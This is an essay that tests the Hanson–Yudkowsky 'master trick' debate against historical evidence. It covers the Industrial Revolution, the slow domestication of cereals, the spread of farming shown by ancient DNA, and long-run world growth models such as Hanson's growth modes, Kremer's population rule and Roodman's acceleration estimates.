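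Coal mattered more for metalworking, which by 1851 was concentrated near coalfields, especially in the West Midlands. The measure of mechanical skill added nothing to the explanation. The researchers think coal helped textiles indirectly, because cheap heat had allowed English metalworkers to build up their skills over centuries.

Comparisons between countries are harder to test. As *Culture and the Great Escape* points out, only one country could go first, so statistics can do little to decide between explanations of why it was Britain. The county evidence avoids that problem but has only 41 cases, and it cannot show what England as a whole had that France lacked.

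Machine tools offer one telling comparison between France and England. The French inventor Jacques de Vaucanson built a lathe with a sliding tool-holder in about 1750, some forty years before the English toolmaker Henry Maudslay, but nobody in France developed it further. Ibn al-Haytham's optics had also not been developed further. In England, inventors could call on so many skilled workers that by 1791 the engineer John Rennie was complaining that cotton mills had taken London's best clockmakers.

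In his 2019 lecture *'The Holy Land of Industrialism'*, Mokyr argued that Britain led because these engineers, instrument-makers and millwrights were better than any others at putting inventors' designs into practice. They were specialists, but most had learned by apprenticeship, and few exchanged written findings as scientists did. Some did belong to both groups. Kelly and Ó Gráda (2022), in *Connecting the Scientific and Industrial Revolutions*, identify the link as practical mathematics, the work of the teachers, textbook writers and instrument-makers who served navigators and surveyors. James Watt made instruments for the University of Glasgow before he worked on steam.

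The evidence therefore supports Hanson's guess about specialists better than his guess about scale. France had about four times as many people as England in 1750 and a distinguished academy of sciences, but England's most useful mechanics were concentrated around Birmingham, Liverpool and Sheffield, within a day or two's travel of one another. If there was a threshold, it was probably one of density, and the industrial communities that reached it passed on specific techniques, such as how to cut an accurate gear, far more often than a method of discovery.

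## Was farming one idea followed by fast progress with many crops?

Farming was the historical case Yudkowsky was least sure of. He gave its master trick as "I'm going to grow plants", which only names the activity. A more definite rule would be to keep back some seed, sow it in cleared ground, guard it until it ripens, and do the same next year. One person could teach that to another in a day. If it was a master trick, people should have lacked the idea beforehand and become skilled with many crops soon afterwards.

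Hanson's rival explanation is that people settled down once they had accumulated enough small innovations in managing plants and animals. In *A History Of Foom*, on Overcoming Bias, he notes that many changes arrived at about the same time in each great transition, so it is hard to tell which one made the others possible. In a later post on the blog, he gives more weight to the effects of settling. He suggests that once people lived more densely and stayed in one place, their scattered routes for travel, trade and conquest could join into a single network.

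To test either account, we have to separate three things that people often call "farming". Cultivation is planting and tending. Domestication is the genetic change that follows in a plant or animal. Agriculture is a way of life that depends mainly on cultivating domesticated crops. Arranz-Otaegui and Roe (2023) point out in *Revisiting the concept of the 'Neolithic Founder Crops' in southwest Asia* that researchers in the 1980s used the three words interchangeably because they thought all three had happened quickly and together.

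### Did foragers know how to grow plants?

In 1968 the archaeologist Kent Flannery argued that nobody had needed to discover planting, because every known human group knew that plants grow from seeds. Unenumerated (2006), a blog on law and economic history, makes the same point, noting that prehistoric foragers had brains as large as ours and knew far more about plants than most people do now.

Some foragers did much of a farmer's work without sowing anything. In the 1930s the anthropologist Julian Steward described how the Paiute of Owens Valley, in eastern California, dammed a creek each spring and led the water through long ditches to meadows of wild plants with edible roots. They chose a man to manage the water and alternated between two plots each year. Some archaeologists suspect that the Paiute had learned irrigation from Spanish or American settlers, but even if they did, they used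 it on wild plants. In Arnhem Land, in northern Australia, women digging up wild yams left the top of the tuber in the ground so that it would grow again. Oregon State University's *The Origins of Agriculture* adds that foragers in many parts of the world set controlled fires at regular intervals, which increased the number of edible seed-bearing plants and attracted game.

Aboriginal people on the Cape York Peninsula traded with gardeners on the nearby islands of the Torres Strait, yet they went on foraging. So people could know about gardening and not want to take it up. *From Foraging to Farming* (2004) draws a similar conclusion from the wider record. It argues that the invention of agriculture was not a dramatic technical advance, and that the important question is why certain societies came to depend on it so much more heavily between ten thousand and two thousand years ago.

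But all these foragers lived thousands of years after the first farmers, so their knowledge cannot prove what people knew during the last ice age. We also need plant remains from that period.

### How archaeologists recognise a domesticated cereal

When an ear of wild wheat or barley ripens, it breaks apart, or "shatters", and its segments fall to the ground and sow themselves. A few plants carry a mutation that makes the ear tough instead of brittle, so it stays in one piece. This is a severe handicap in the wild, because the seeds stay on the stalk, but an advantage in a field. A harvester who cuts ripe stalks with a sickle loses many of the brittle ears and keeps the tough ones, so the seed for next year's sowing contains slightly more from tough ears. After enough harvests, nearly all the plants have tough ears and can no longer spread without people.

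This happens only with certain ways of harvesting. Beating ripe grain into a basket collects mainly from brittle plants. Cutting the crop while it is still green collects equally from brittle and non-brittle plants, so it doesn't change the next crop.

Charred ears often survive for thousands of years. A brittle ear leaves smooth scars where its segments separated, while a tough ear leaves rough ones because someone had to thresh it apart. Arranz-Otaegui and Roe treat a sample with under 10% rough scars as wild and one with more than about 20% as on the way to domestication. Other researchers they cite require more than 80%, together with grains at least 20% larger, to call a crop fully domesticated.

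### A trial 23,000 years ago?

In 1989 drought and heavy pumping lowered the Sea of Galilee, in Israel, and exposed Ohalo II, a camp of six brush huts that the lake had flooded soon after its inhabitants left. The camp is about 23,000 years old, based on more than 50 radiocarbon dates, according to *Composite Sickles and Cereal Harvesting Methods at 23,000-Years-Old Ohalo II, Israel*. Silt and a lack of oxygen preserved about 150,000 charred seeds and fruits.

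The inhabitants stayed there all year and gathered more than 140 kinds of plant. Snir, Nadel and colleagues (2015), in *The Origin of Cultivation and Proto-Weeds, Long Before Neolithic Farming*, argue that they also tried growing cereals on a small scale. They offer four kinds of evidence:

- The huts contained 9,703 grains of wild wheat, barley and oats. Many lay around a grinding slab that still had cereal starch on it.
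- Another 15,726 seeds came from 13 species that now grow as weeds in fields or on disturbed ground.
- Flint blades from the site have a polish like the one the researchers produced by cutting half-ripe wild cereals. One blade also has marks from a handle.
- Of 320 barley segments, 36% had rough scars, as did 25% of 148 wheat segments.

The last finding would normally count as a sign of domestication, but Snir and colleagues do not claim the plants were domesticated. They rejected the explanation that the inhabitants had cut wild ears before they were ripe, because green ears from wild fields still break cleanly once dried. They think the inhabitants probably sowed small plots, that the plants began to change, and that the change disappeared when people stopped sowing. They found no evidence that anyone continued the experiment.

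The Ohalo "weeds" are weaker evidence of planting than they look, because they could have come from wild meadows. Arranz-Otaegui and Roe cite a 2022 study of much later sites, from the start of the Neolithic, which found that supposed field weeds belonged to natural, untilled grassland. The tools are better evidence of how these people used cereals. Whether or not they planted anything, they were cutting cereals with sickles and grinding the grain some 11,000 years before farming took hold.

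That interval is about as long as the time between the first farmers and the present. If Snir and colleagues are right, farming fails our second test, because people had the idea and made little progress with it. Even if they are wrong, people who lived all year beside heaps of wild grain very likely noticed it sprouting.

### How long did domestication take?

For a long time, researchers expected domestication to be quick. In 1990 the archaeobotanist Gordon Hillman and the biologist Stuart Davies estimated from experiments with wild wheat that farmers using sickles could have unintentionally domesticated it within 200 years, and perhaps in as few as 20 or 30. *Reticulated Origin of Domesticated Emmer Wheat Supports a Dynamic Model* describes how much such experiments influenced early work on domestication.

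The charred ears do not fit that estimate. In 2006 Ken-ichi Tanno and George Willcox examined wheat from sites in Turkey and Syria and found that brittle ears were still common some 2,000 years after tough ones had appeared. Dorian Fuller and colleagues found the same gradual change in Chinese rice. At Tianluoshan, near the mouth of the Yangtze, the tough form rose from 27% to 39% between about 6,900 and 6,600 years ago. In 2011 Michael Purugganan and Fuller found that crops had evolved roughly as fast as wild species do under natural selection. In a larger comparison in 2014, Fuller and colleagues found that tough ears generally evolved faster than large seeds, but that most traits took centuries to millennia to change in every region they examined.

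A rough calculation shows how weak the selection must have been. These cereals live for one year and mostly fertilise themselves, so a small advantage compounds with each harvest. Suppose the tough form rises from 1% of the plants to 80%. The ratio of tough to brittle plants then increases 396-fold, from 1:99 to 4:1. For this to happen in 100 harvests, a tough plant must contribute about 6% more seed to the next crop than a brittle one. Over 3,000 harvests, it needs to contribute only 0.2% more. The rise at Tianluoshan implies an advantage of a little under 0.2% a year.

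With an advantage that small, no farmer would have seen any change in a lifetime. Early cultivators can hardly have been choosing tough ears on purpose, since anyone who sowed only the best plants could have bred a fully tough-eared crop in a few decades. Perhaps they often harvested their crops before they were ripe, or added wild grain to their seed in bad years. Robin Allaby, Fuller and Terence Brown showed in a 2008 simulation that slow domestication with several starting points could leave genetic patterns that earlier researchers had taken as proof of a single, quick domestication.

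Some researchers think domestication was fast. *Synchronous Environmental and Cultural Change in the Emergence of Agricultural Economies* describes this model, in which knowledgeable people in one "core area", in southeastern Turkey and northern Syria, deliberately chose a set of species and domesticated them in a short time. This is much closer to Yudkowsky's picture than the slow account is. Supporters of the fast model dispute how their opponents interpret the remains. *When half is more than the whole*, for example, calls for re-examining how archaeologists tell brittle from tough ears, and treats larger seeds as an improvement that came after domestication. Ohalo II might also support the fast model, since Snir and colleagues suggest that tough ears became common there quickly.

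The slow model currently has more evidence behind it, especially because it also fits rice. But it concerns the plants' genes, and farmers may have learned to sow, store and weed much faster than their crops evolved. They were certainly planting on purpose early on, because someone had to carry emmer wheat seed to Cyprus by boat. Arranz-Otaegui and Roe report that emmer reached the island between about 10,800 and 10,400 years ago, when domesticated forms were only just appearing on the mainland.

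If there was a missing idea, selective breeding is a better candidate than planting. The rule "breed only from the best" is easy to state, needs no instruments and works on wheat, sheep and dogs. Farmers applied it unevenly for thousands of years. Robert Bakewell, an eighteenth-century English farmer, was perhaps the first to apply it to livestock systematically and succeed. Hybrid corn, the "method of inventing" that Griliches studied, grew out of the same idea. Selective breeding was probably a master trick, but people didn't use it to full effect until about 10,000 years after farming began.

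### Did skill with other crops come quickly?

Yudkowsky's version requires that people who could grow one plant soon learned to grow others. For decades the standard account of early farming in southwest Asia seemed to fit this. In 1988 Daniel Zohary and Maria Hopf named eight "founder crops": emmer wheat, einkorn wheat, barley, lentil, pea, chickpea, bitter vetch and flax. Zohary thought early farmers domesticated all eight at nearly the same time and then carried them as a package to Europe, Central Asia and the Nile Valley.

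Arranz-Otaegui and Roe tested this by combining three databases of plant remains, which together covered 457 kinds of plant in 240 collections from 135 sites. Only three collections contained all eight founder crops, and none of those was older than about 10,200 years. Pea and bitter vetch became common only around 9,000 years ago, and chickpea was extremely rare throughout the Neolithic. People also grew several cereals that are not among the eight, including one wheat that farmers later abandoned and archaeologists identified only recently.

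The dates differ widely from plant to plant. Those in the table come from Arranz-Otaegui and Roe, except for the domestication of fruit.

| Plant | Use of the wild form | Clear signs of the domesticated form |
|---|---|---|
| Emmer wheat | Rare before 10,700 years ago | About 10,700 years ago |
| Barley | More than 260,000 grains in a store at Gilgal I, in the Jordan Valley, over 10,700 years ago | About 10,500 years ago |
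| One-grained einkorn wheat | A main cereal at a Syrian site 12,300 to 10,800 years ago | 9,100 to 8,400 years ago |
| Oats | More than 120,000 grains in a store at Gilgal I 11,500 to 11,100 years ago | Bronze or Iron Age, in Europe |
| Grapes and olives | Increasing from about 8,000 years ago | 6,500 to 5,000 years ago |

Yudkowsky's best evidence comes from the first few centuries. Domesticated emmer and barley appear within about 200 years of each other, and by 10,400 years ago farmers in central Turkey also had "naked" cereals, whose grain comes free of its husk easily. That looks like a skill spreading from one crop to the next. But if each crop took about 2,000 years to change, people had begun growing all of them long before, and the dates show only when several slow changes reached the same stage.

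Oats are hard for both sides to explain. The people at Gilgal I stored huge quantities of oats beside their barley, so they may have been growing them. Yet people domesticated oats only thousands of years later, on another continent. Knowing how to grow barley evidently did not lead people to persist with every similar grass.

The first domesticated fruits appeared at least 4,000 years after the first domesticated wheat. *A tale of two agricultural revolutions*, a 2025 study of crops in the southern Levant, places them in the Chalcolithic, about 6,500 to 5,000 years ago, and their full establishment in the Early Bronze Age that followed. The fig may be an exception. In 2006 Mordechai Kislev and colleagues argued that people at Gilgal I were already planting branches of a seedless kind, but other botanists replied that wild fig trees can also produce seedless fruit.

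The delay has a botanical explanation. Wheat sown from seed closely resembles its parent, so a farmer who saves good seed usually gets a good crop. Grapes and olives grown from seed vary enormously and are mostly worse than the parent, so growers have to plant cuttings from good plants instead and wait years for the first harvest. Apples and pears rarely root from cuttings, so growers have to graft them, which means joining a shoot to the roots of another tree. Orchards of those fruits became common only in the first millennium BC. Each group of plants needed its own technique, which weakens the claim that one idea served them all.

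The order was different in New Guinea. Early farmers there grew bananas, taro and yams, which people propagate by replanting pieces of the plant. These farmers began with the technique that farmers in southwest Asia needed for fruit, and they had much less need to save seed.

The first farmers also kept eating wild food after they had crops. Wallace, Jones and colleagues (2018), in *Re-analysis of archaeobotanical remains from pre- and early agricultural sites*, found no evidence that the range of wild plants people ate in southwest Asia narrowed as farming began. In the collections that Arranz-Otaegui and Roe studied, wheat rose from under 5% of the plant remains at the start of the Neolithic to nearly a quarter by its end, more than 4,000 years later. These shares may exaggerate the role of crops, since cereals survive charring better than most leaves and roots. For most of this time farming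 was one of several food sources, and people gradually relied on it more, much as Hanson would expect.

### Why did several peoples start within a few thousand years?

Farming began more than once. Cinema Verde's *The Invention of Agriculture* (2024) says it began independently at least seven times, all in about the last 12,000 years, after about 200,000 years of foraging. The places usually listed include southwest Asia, China, New Guinea, Mexico, the Andes, eastern North America and the region south of the Sahara. Genetic evidence confirms some of these separate starts. According to *Genetics and Genomics of African Rice (Oryza glaberrima Steud) Domestication*, farmers in Africa and Asia domesticated two different species of rice, and selection often acted on the same genes in both, but usually through different mutations.

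This pattern is very unlikely if people were waiting for a rare idea. Suppose seven isolated peoples each had the idea at a random time in the last 50,000 years. The chance that all seven had it in the last 12,000 years is (12/50)^7, or about 1 in 22,000. The coincidence is far too great for luck alone, even though populations grew over that time, which makes late inventions more likely than the calculation assumes, and archaeologists would probably miss early attempts that failed.

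The similar timing is also hard to explain on Hanson's view. People had lived in New Guinea for tens of thousands of years before they farmed, and in the Americas for a much shorter time. If each population had to build up its own stock of small innovations, there is no obvious reason for them all to have reached the threshold for farming at roughly the same time.

A change that affected the whole world would explain the timing better. In 2001 Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued that farming was impossible in the last ice age and, in the long run, compulsory after it. Ice cores from Greenland show that temperatures during the ice age could swing sharply within decades, so a group that relied on a few crops would soon have seen them fail. The ice age was also drier, and the air held only about two thirds as much carbon dioxide as it did afterwards, which slowed plant growth.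 Once the climate settled, some 11,600 years ago, farming could keep improving. Farmers could feed more people from the same land, so groups that farmed tended to outnumber groups that did not.

On this account, the trial at Ohalo II took place in the worst possible conditions, which would explain why it led nowhere. The argument explains less well why farmers in eastern North America domesticated their first crops only about 5,000 years ago, long after the climate had stabilized. Richerson and colleagues attributed such delays partly to how slowly people develop new techniques and institutions. This leaves a role for Hanson's small innovations, which could start to accumulate only once the climate allowed it. How fast they accumulated then determined when agriculture resulted.

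The economist Andrea Matranga proposed a different climatic cause in *The Ant and the Grasshopper* (2024). Slow changes in the Earth's orbit had made summers hotter and winters colder in much of the northern hemisphere, and the difference peaked around the end of the ice age. Where food is plentiful in summer and scarce in winter, foragers benefit from storing it, but they cannot keep moving with heavy stores. Once they have settled, they lose little by planting. Matranga compared climate records with when farming began around the world and found that people were more likely both to invent and to adopt it where the seasons differed more.

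Archaeology supports the order of events in this theory. KUNC's *Why Humans Took Up Farming* (2013) describes foragers in what is now Iraq who lived in small villages near a gazelle migration route and built stores for wild grain they could not eat at once. *Pathways to plant domestication in Southeast Anatolia* reports that several of the earliest Neolithic sites in the upper Tigris basin show no sign that people made intensive use of the ancestors of crops. So people could settle without knowing much about managing cereals, which is roughly the reverse of Hanson's account. His account is better supported if the innovations that mattered were sickles, grindstones and storage pits.

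### Was farming worth the work?

A master trick should make problems easier to solve, but the first farmers may have worked harder for their food than foragers did. In 2011 the economist Samuel Bowles compared the calories obtained per hour of labour by recent foragers and by farmers who had hand tools and plenty of land. He counted time spent storing and processing food as well as getting it. The estimates are uncertain, but they did not support the idea that early farmers produced more per hour than foragers, and the farmers probably produced less. Skeletons provide further evidence, since in many regions people became shorter and less healthy when they took up cultivation.

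Farming did produce much more food per hectare than foraging, so a farming group can grow larger on the same land even if its members are individually no better off. *Human transition from foraging to farming was a gradual co-evolution* (2013) quotes the science writer Michael Gross, who contrasted the gain per hectare with the gain per person and concluded that farming did not arrive through key inventions, as the steam engine and the aeroplane did.

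Early farmers also had to keep their harvest. Unenumerated argues that this difficulty, rather than ignorance, had held farming back, because somebody had to protect the seedlings for months and then gather the crop before an enemy or an envious neighbour did. Sharing also reduced the reward for planting. If ten families shared everything, a family that grew ten baskets of grain would eat only one basket's worth. Bowles and Jung-Kyoo Choi argue that farming and private property had to develop together, because few people would plant without secure ownership, and ownership was hard to enforce over wild food scattered across a landscape. Villagers who already owned houses and stores of grain were in the best position to begin.

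If that is right, the new element was a set of social rules. Like the open publication that Mokyr described among scholars, these rules depend on many people following them at once, so one clever person could not have introduced them alone.

### Did farmers spread, or did the idea?

Hanson said farming spread about equally through migrating farmers and through local people who joined or copied them. That split mattered to the motion because it indicated how much the first movers gained. In 2011 geneticists had to rely mostly on the DNA of living people, whose ancestors had moved many times since farming spread, but they can now read the genomes of early farmers.

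Farming spread through Europe far more by migration than by local foragers adopting it. Farmers from what is now Turkey entered southeastern Europe about 8,500 years ago, and the earliest farmers in central Europe usually owed over 90% of their ancestry to them. Over the next two thousand years or so, the share from local foragers grew, often to between 20% and 30%. Penn State's *Ancient DNA reveals farming spread through migration* estimates that foragers adopting farming contributed only about 0.5% to its spread. It also estimates that about one farmer in 1,000 converted a forager each year, which would give a village of 100 farmers about one convert a decade.

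The two kinds of figure measure different things, since a forager's child who grew up in a farming village added to the foragers' share of ancestry but may have done little to speed up farming's advance. On either measure, Hanson's figure of one half for copying is much too high for Europe.

Farming sometimes spread without large movements of people. In 2019 Michal Feldman and colleagues compared a forager who lived in central Turkey about 15,000 years ago with farmers from the same region, and found that the farmers owed 80% to 90% of their ancestry to the local foragers. The first farmers of western Iran belonged to a genetically distinct population. Farming or its ingredients must therefore have passed between groups that rarely intermarried, unless each of them developed it alone. *Ideas traveled farther than people in the early days of farming* describes similar findings by Turkish and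 Swiss scientists in western Turkey and the Aegean, where migrants brought the new way of life to some places and it spread to others without them. In Morocco, European farmers arrived about 7,400 years ago, and some of the local people soon took up farming without mixing with them.

Growers could take their skills only where their crops would grow well, and some kinds of farming hardly spread at all. W. W. Norton's *The Spread of Agriculture* gives the examples of teff, a grain that stayed largely in the Ethiopian highlands, and potatoes, which barely left the high Andes before 1500. Manioc, by contrast, spread from Amazonia to the Caribbean islands.

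If farmers from Turkey largely replaced the population of Europe, farming is a harder comparison for Yudkowsky to beat than Hanson supposed. Yet the farmers did not depend on secret knowledge. *The birth of farming was driven by people, not the planet* reports a model of Denmark in which farmers came to outnumber foragers after about 450 years, while many foragers were still there after 700, so the foragers had centuries in which to watch and copy. Hanson relied on copying to even out the gains from an innovation, but in much of Europe it hardly did so, because the farmers' numbers grew faster than their neighbours took up farming.

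### From farming to writing

Yudkowsky's account in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) was more careful than his remark in the debate. He doubted that a hundred times as many people would produce a hundred times as much useful thought, especially before writing. He thought farming mattered because people who stayed in one place traded repeatedly, so they needed records of debts, and those records became writing. Farming also produced surpluses and cities, which allowed some people to specialise. He guessed that the step from a hundred farmers who occasionally think about a subject to one lifelong specialist was larger than the step from one forager to the hundred farmers.

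The approximate dates below make it possible to check the first of these chains.

| Region where farming began independently | First domesticated crops | First writing |
|---|---|---|
| Southwest Asia | 8700 BC | 3300 BC |
| China | 6000 BC | 1250 BC |
| Mexico and Central America | 8000 BC | 500 BC |
| Andes | 8000 BC | None before the Spanish conquest |
| New Guinea | 5000 BC | None before European contact |
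| Eastern North America | 3000 BC | None before European contact |

Every people known to have invented writing independently already farmed, so farming may well have been necessary for writing. But it was not sufficient, since farmers in three of the six regions never developed writing, although the Incas kept accounts on knotted strings. Even in the fastest case, writing came nearly 5,000 years after farming, which is about as long as writing has existed.

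He was largely right about what the first writing was for. Most of the earliest tablets from Uruk, in what is now Iraq, are accounts. But they record barley, livestock, workers and rations, so they were used mainly to manage large institutions, not to track debts between traders. By then Uruk was a city of tens of thousands of people. The immediate cause of writing was the city and its administration, and farmers had lived in villages for thousands of years without needing either.

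The kind of crop may have determined which farmers took that further step. The economists Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali argued in 2022 that cereals led to states because they are easier to tax than roots. Cereals ripen all at once and keep for years, so an official can see the harvest, seize part of it and use it to feed soldiers and scribes. Roots such as taro and yams can stay in the ground until someone wants to eat them, and they rot soon after they are dug up. Using data from many societies over several thousand years, the economists found that growing cereals led to more complex hierarchies, while more productive land had no such effect. Farmers in New Guinea started as early as many others, but they grew crops like taro and yams, which gave nobody a reason to keep accounts.

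## Did world growth jump after farming and after industry?

Hanson and Yudkowsky both assumed that farming and industry changed the pace of history. In the transcript in Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson said that the world economy began growing a hundred or more times faster when humans appeared, again when farming began and again when industry began, and that each change came "within a very short time". Yudkowsky doubted that an intelligence explosion belonged in the same class, but he did not deny that the three changes had happened.

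If world growth jumped after farming and after industry, something must have caused each jump, and a master trick is one candidate. But growth may have sped up smoothly all along, in which case there are no jumps to explain.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson's claim goes back to his 2000 paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*. In it, he tried to describe two million years of history with a handful of growth modes, which are long periods in which the world economy doubles at a roughly steady rate.

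Hanson used 54 estimates of world output, mostly from the economist Brad DeLong. Production records don't exist for most of the period they cover, so DeLong started from population estimates and inferred income per person from how fast the population was growing. For dates before 10,000 BC, Hanson instead used two newer population figures of about 10,000 people in 2 million BC and about half a million in 750,000 BC.

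Hanson first added together several exponential curves, each with its own starting size and doubling time, and found that he needed four. He then tried a formula that lets the change from one mode to the next be fast or slow:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old economy, y is the new one, and a sets how sharp the change is. If a is 1, the formula adds the two. A large value of a makes growth switch quickly to the faster mode, and a value near zero makes the switch very gradual. With this formula he needed only three curves.

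| Mode | Doubling time with four curves | Began to dominate | Doubling time with three curves | Began to dominate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| No clear interpretation | 58 years | 1730 | not needed | not needed |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The best value of *a* was 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. Hanson's explanation was that farming competed with hunting for land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other.

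These values also determine how long each change took. For farming, the growth rate went from 10% to 90% of the way to its new level in about 2,400 years, less than three doublings of the farming economy. For industry, the same change takes about 430 years, or nearly 70 doublings at the new rate, and will not finish until the twenty-third century. So on Hanson's preferred fit, farming was a jump only relative to how slowly the economy grew at the time, and industry was hardly a jump at all.

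He later changed his view of farming. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he supposes that the farming and industrial transitions were about equally smooth, with growth speeding up from around 100,000 to 5,000 years ago much as it did from 1600 to 1900.

### More people, more ideas

The main rival to Hanson's model has no modes. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts from the fact that any number of people can use the same idea at once. More people therefore produce more ideas that everyone can use, and better technology feeds more people. If population always rises to the limit that technology allows, the result is

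growth rate of population = s × population

where s is a constant. Suppose there are 100 million people and their number is growing by 0.05% a year. Growth quickens as the population rises, so it reaches 200 million after 1,000 years. The next doubling takes 500 years and the one after that 250, and after 2,000 years the population is infinite.

Kremer's figures put world population at 100 million in 500 BC and about 195 million in AD 500, close to the example. Jones (1999) reuses these figures in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* But they give only 265 million for AD 1000, when the example reaches 400 million. DeLong (1998) gives 425 million for 1500, when the example reaches infinity.

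The rule works better over longer spans. The population between 1900 and 1950 was about 480 times as large as between 10,000 and 5000 BC, and on these figures it grew about 150 times as fast. Kremer also compared societies isolated from one another and found that those that started with larger populations later advanced and grew faster. The Old World, the Americas and Australia fit this pattern, but larger landmasses also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate.

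*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) uses a more flexible rule, in which the growth rate is s × (output)^B. The growth rate is constant if B is 0 and follows Kremer's rule if B is 1. Roodman estimated B at 0.55 from world output since 10,000 BC, allowing for random shocks. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. He writes that on a suitable graph the agricultural and industrial revolutions "shrink to gentle undulations".

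Any B above zero eventually leads to infinite output, and Roodman's median date for this is 2047. He does not take the date literally, but he thinks it shows that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. A similar forecast from 1960 gives reason for caution. Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to population and predicted that it would become infinite on 13 November 2026, but population growth has been slowing for decades because birth rates fell.

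Recent growth has also been slower than Hanson's model predicts. His three-curve fit implies that the world economy should have doubled from its 2000 size by about 2013, but according to Roodman it took until 2019.

The smooth curve doesn't fit the rise of industry well either. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman reports that his model, fitted only to data up to 1700, gives about a 10% chance of output being as high as it was in 1820. The actual output is therefore mildly surprising under the model, and he accepts that growth may speed up in episodes.

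### How good are the ancient figures?

Roodman was commenting on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), a critique of the evidence by the AI-governance researcher Ben Garfinkel. Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

Agreement between different series is only weak evidence that they are accurate, because they may share sources. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that Kremer and the economic historian Angus Maddison both relied heavily on the same 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. McEvedy and Jones gave figures for the Maghreb before the nineteenth century while admitting that they had nothing to base them on. They also often inferred a region's population from their view of its economy, so researchers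 who use the atlas to study economic growth may be recovering the compilers' opinions.

Modest errors in population estimates can reverse the result. On Kremer's and DeLong's figures, population grew by about 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and by 0.061% a year from then until 1500, which looks like acceleration. If the population in AD 1 was 255 million instead of 170 million, the rates become 0.042% and 0.034%, which means growth slowed. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who defends smooth acceleration, accepted in reply to Garfinkel that an error of this size is plausible.

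Garfinkel also fitted a rule like Roodman's to the population figures up to 1700. His estimate of B ranged from roughly −0.2 to 0.5, so steady growth fits those figures about as well as acceleration does. He is confident only that growth rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, and he thinks a one-off change explains this at least as well as a long-standing trend.

Hanson's modes still face objections. Garfinkel considers them the neatest alternative to smooth acceleration, but he thinks growth before industry was more likely irregular, with a rough upper limit in each era. Christiano objects that three exponentials need more parameters than one accelerating curve and fit the years after 1500 badly. He suspects that people take them seriously mainly because the idea of two revolutions is already traditional. The hunting mode is especially weak because Hanson had only two figures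 for nearly two million years.

### Counting radiocarbon dates

Radiocarbon dates provide an independent, rough estimate of how populations changed. Larger populations leave behind more charcoal, bone and other datable material, so archaeologists count the dates from each century and correct for older material that has decayed.

Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, applied this method to 7,900 dates from Wyoming and Colorado, where people lived by foraging. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago the population grew by about 0.04% a year, doubling roughly every 1,700 years. Published estimates for Australia and for Europe, where people were farming or starting to farm, gave about the same rate. Zahid and colleagues concluded that farming had not raised long-term growth, and that climate or human biology had probably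 set the rate everywhere.

This is a serious problem for Hanson's account of farming, because these foragers were multiplying about 130 times as fast as the rate in his hunting mode, without farming. Growth must have been slower at some earlier time, since steady growth of 0.04% a year up to the billion people alive in 1800 would imply only a few individuals 50,000 years ago. But growth may have sped up long before anyone farmed.

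Christiano distrusts counts of dates when people are changing how they live, since a farming village may leave more datable rubbish per person than a foraging camp. North America was also recently settled, so foragers there could spread into empty land.

Other radiocarbon studies suggest that farming brought a temporary boom. *Amplitude of travelling front as inferred from 14C predicts levels of genetic admixture among European early farmers* (2017) reports that population grew steadily across Europe and the Near East, with no lasting departure from the growth trend seen among foragers. But population was above that trend for about 500 years from 7,800 years ago, when farming was spreading through Europe. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (2023) finds that population in the central Mediterranean rose markedly when farming arrived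 about 8,100 years ago and peaked some 600 years later.

### A larger capacity or faster growth?

In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson observed that each change sped up growth without immediately increasing capacity, and took this as a sign that innovations were spreading better. He concluded that any improvement in human brains must have worked mainly in the same way.

His observation depends a good deal on his choice of equation. Each new mode in his model starts tiny and grows at a fixed rate, so the model cannot represent a sudden gain in capacity. Such a gain could also look like faster growth if it spread slowly. Suppose farming let the same land support ten times as many people, but farmers needed 2,000 years to settle and fill it. Population would grow by about 0.12% a year throughout, faster than in Hanson's farming mode.

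If farming brought a one-off gain, growth would fall back once farmers had used it up. The European booms look more like that than like a permanently higher growth rate. The evidence for Hanson's claim is stronger for industry, since growth has stayed far above its old level for two centuries.

It is plausible, but not certain, that faster growth means inventions were spreading faster. Suppose ten regions each make one invention a century that raises output by 1%. Every region grows by 1% a century if no invention spreads, and by about 10.5% if they all do. Better communication can therefore raise growth about tenfold without any increase in the rate of invention.

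But ten times as many inventions in each region could do the same. Garfinkel suggests other causes of faster growth in farming societies: they cleared land, acquired draft animals, and could accumulate equipment that mobile foragers could not carry. He also lists the spread of crops and livestock, which does fit Hanson's view.

For industry, Hanson's 2000 paper offers more direct evidence. The number of scientific journals doubled every 15 years, important discoveries every 20 and American engineers every 10. All three grew at about the rate he found for industry. He took this as weak evidence for the explanation he still favoured in 2008, networks of specialists. But more engineers and journals could equally mean that more people were inventing things.

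### Does output measure knowledge?

Yudkowsky's more basic objection was that population and output do not measure how fast people produce knowledge. He said in the debate that hiring twice as many researchers yields twice as many papers but not twice as much progress, and that six billion people are not six billion times as smart as one.

There are good historical examples to support his point. Potatoes and maize from the Americas helped Old World populations grow after 1500, but American farmers had domesticated both plants thousands of years earlier. Newton's *Principia* added enormously to knowledge but did little to increase harvests. When most people live near subsistence, discoveries show up in population figures only if they help feed people.

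This objection counts heavily against Kremer's strict rule but less against smooth acceleration in general. Growth can still speed up if twice as many people make only somewhat more progress, and in Roodman's model it speeds up even when research becomes steadily less productive. If the objection holds, it also prevents Yudkowsky from citing rapid economic growth as evidence that science was a master trick.

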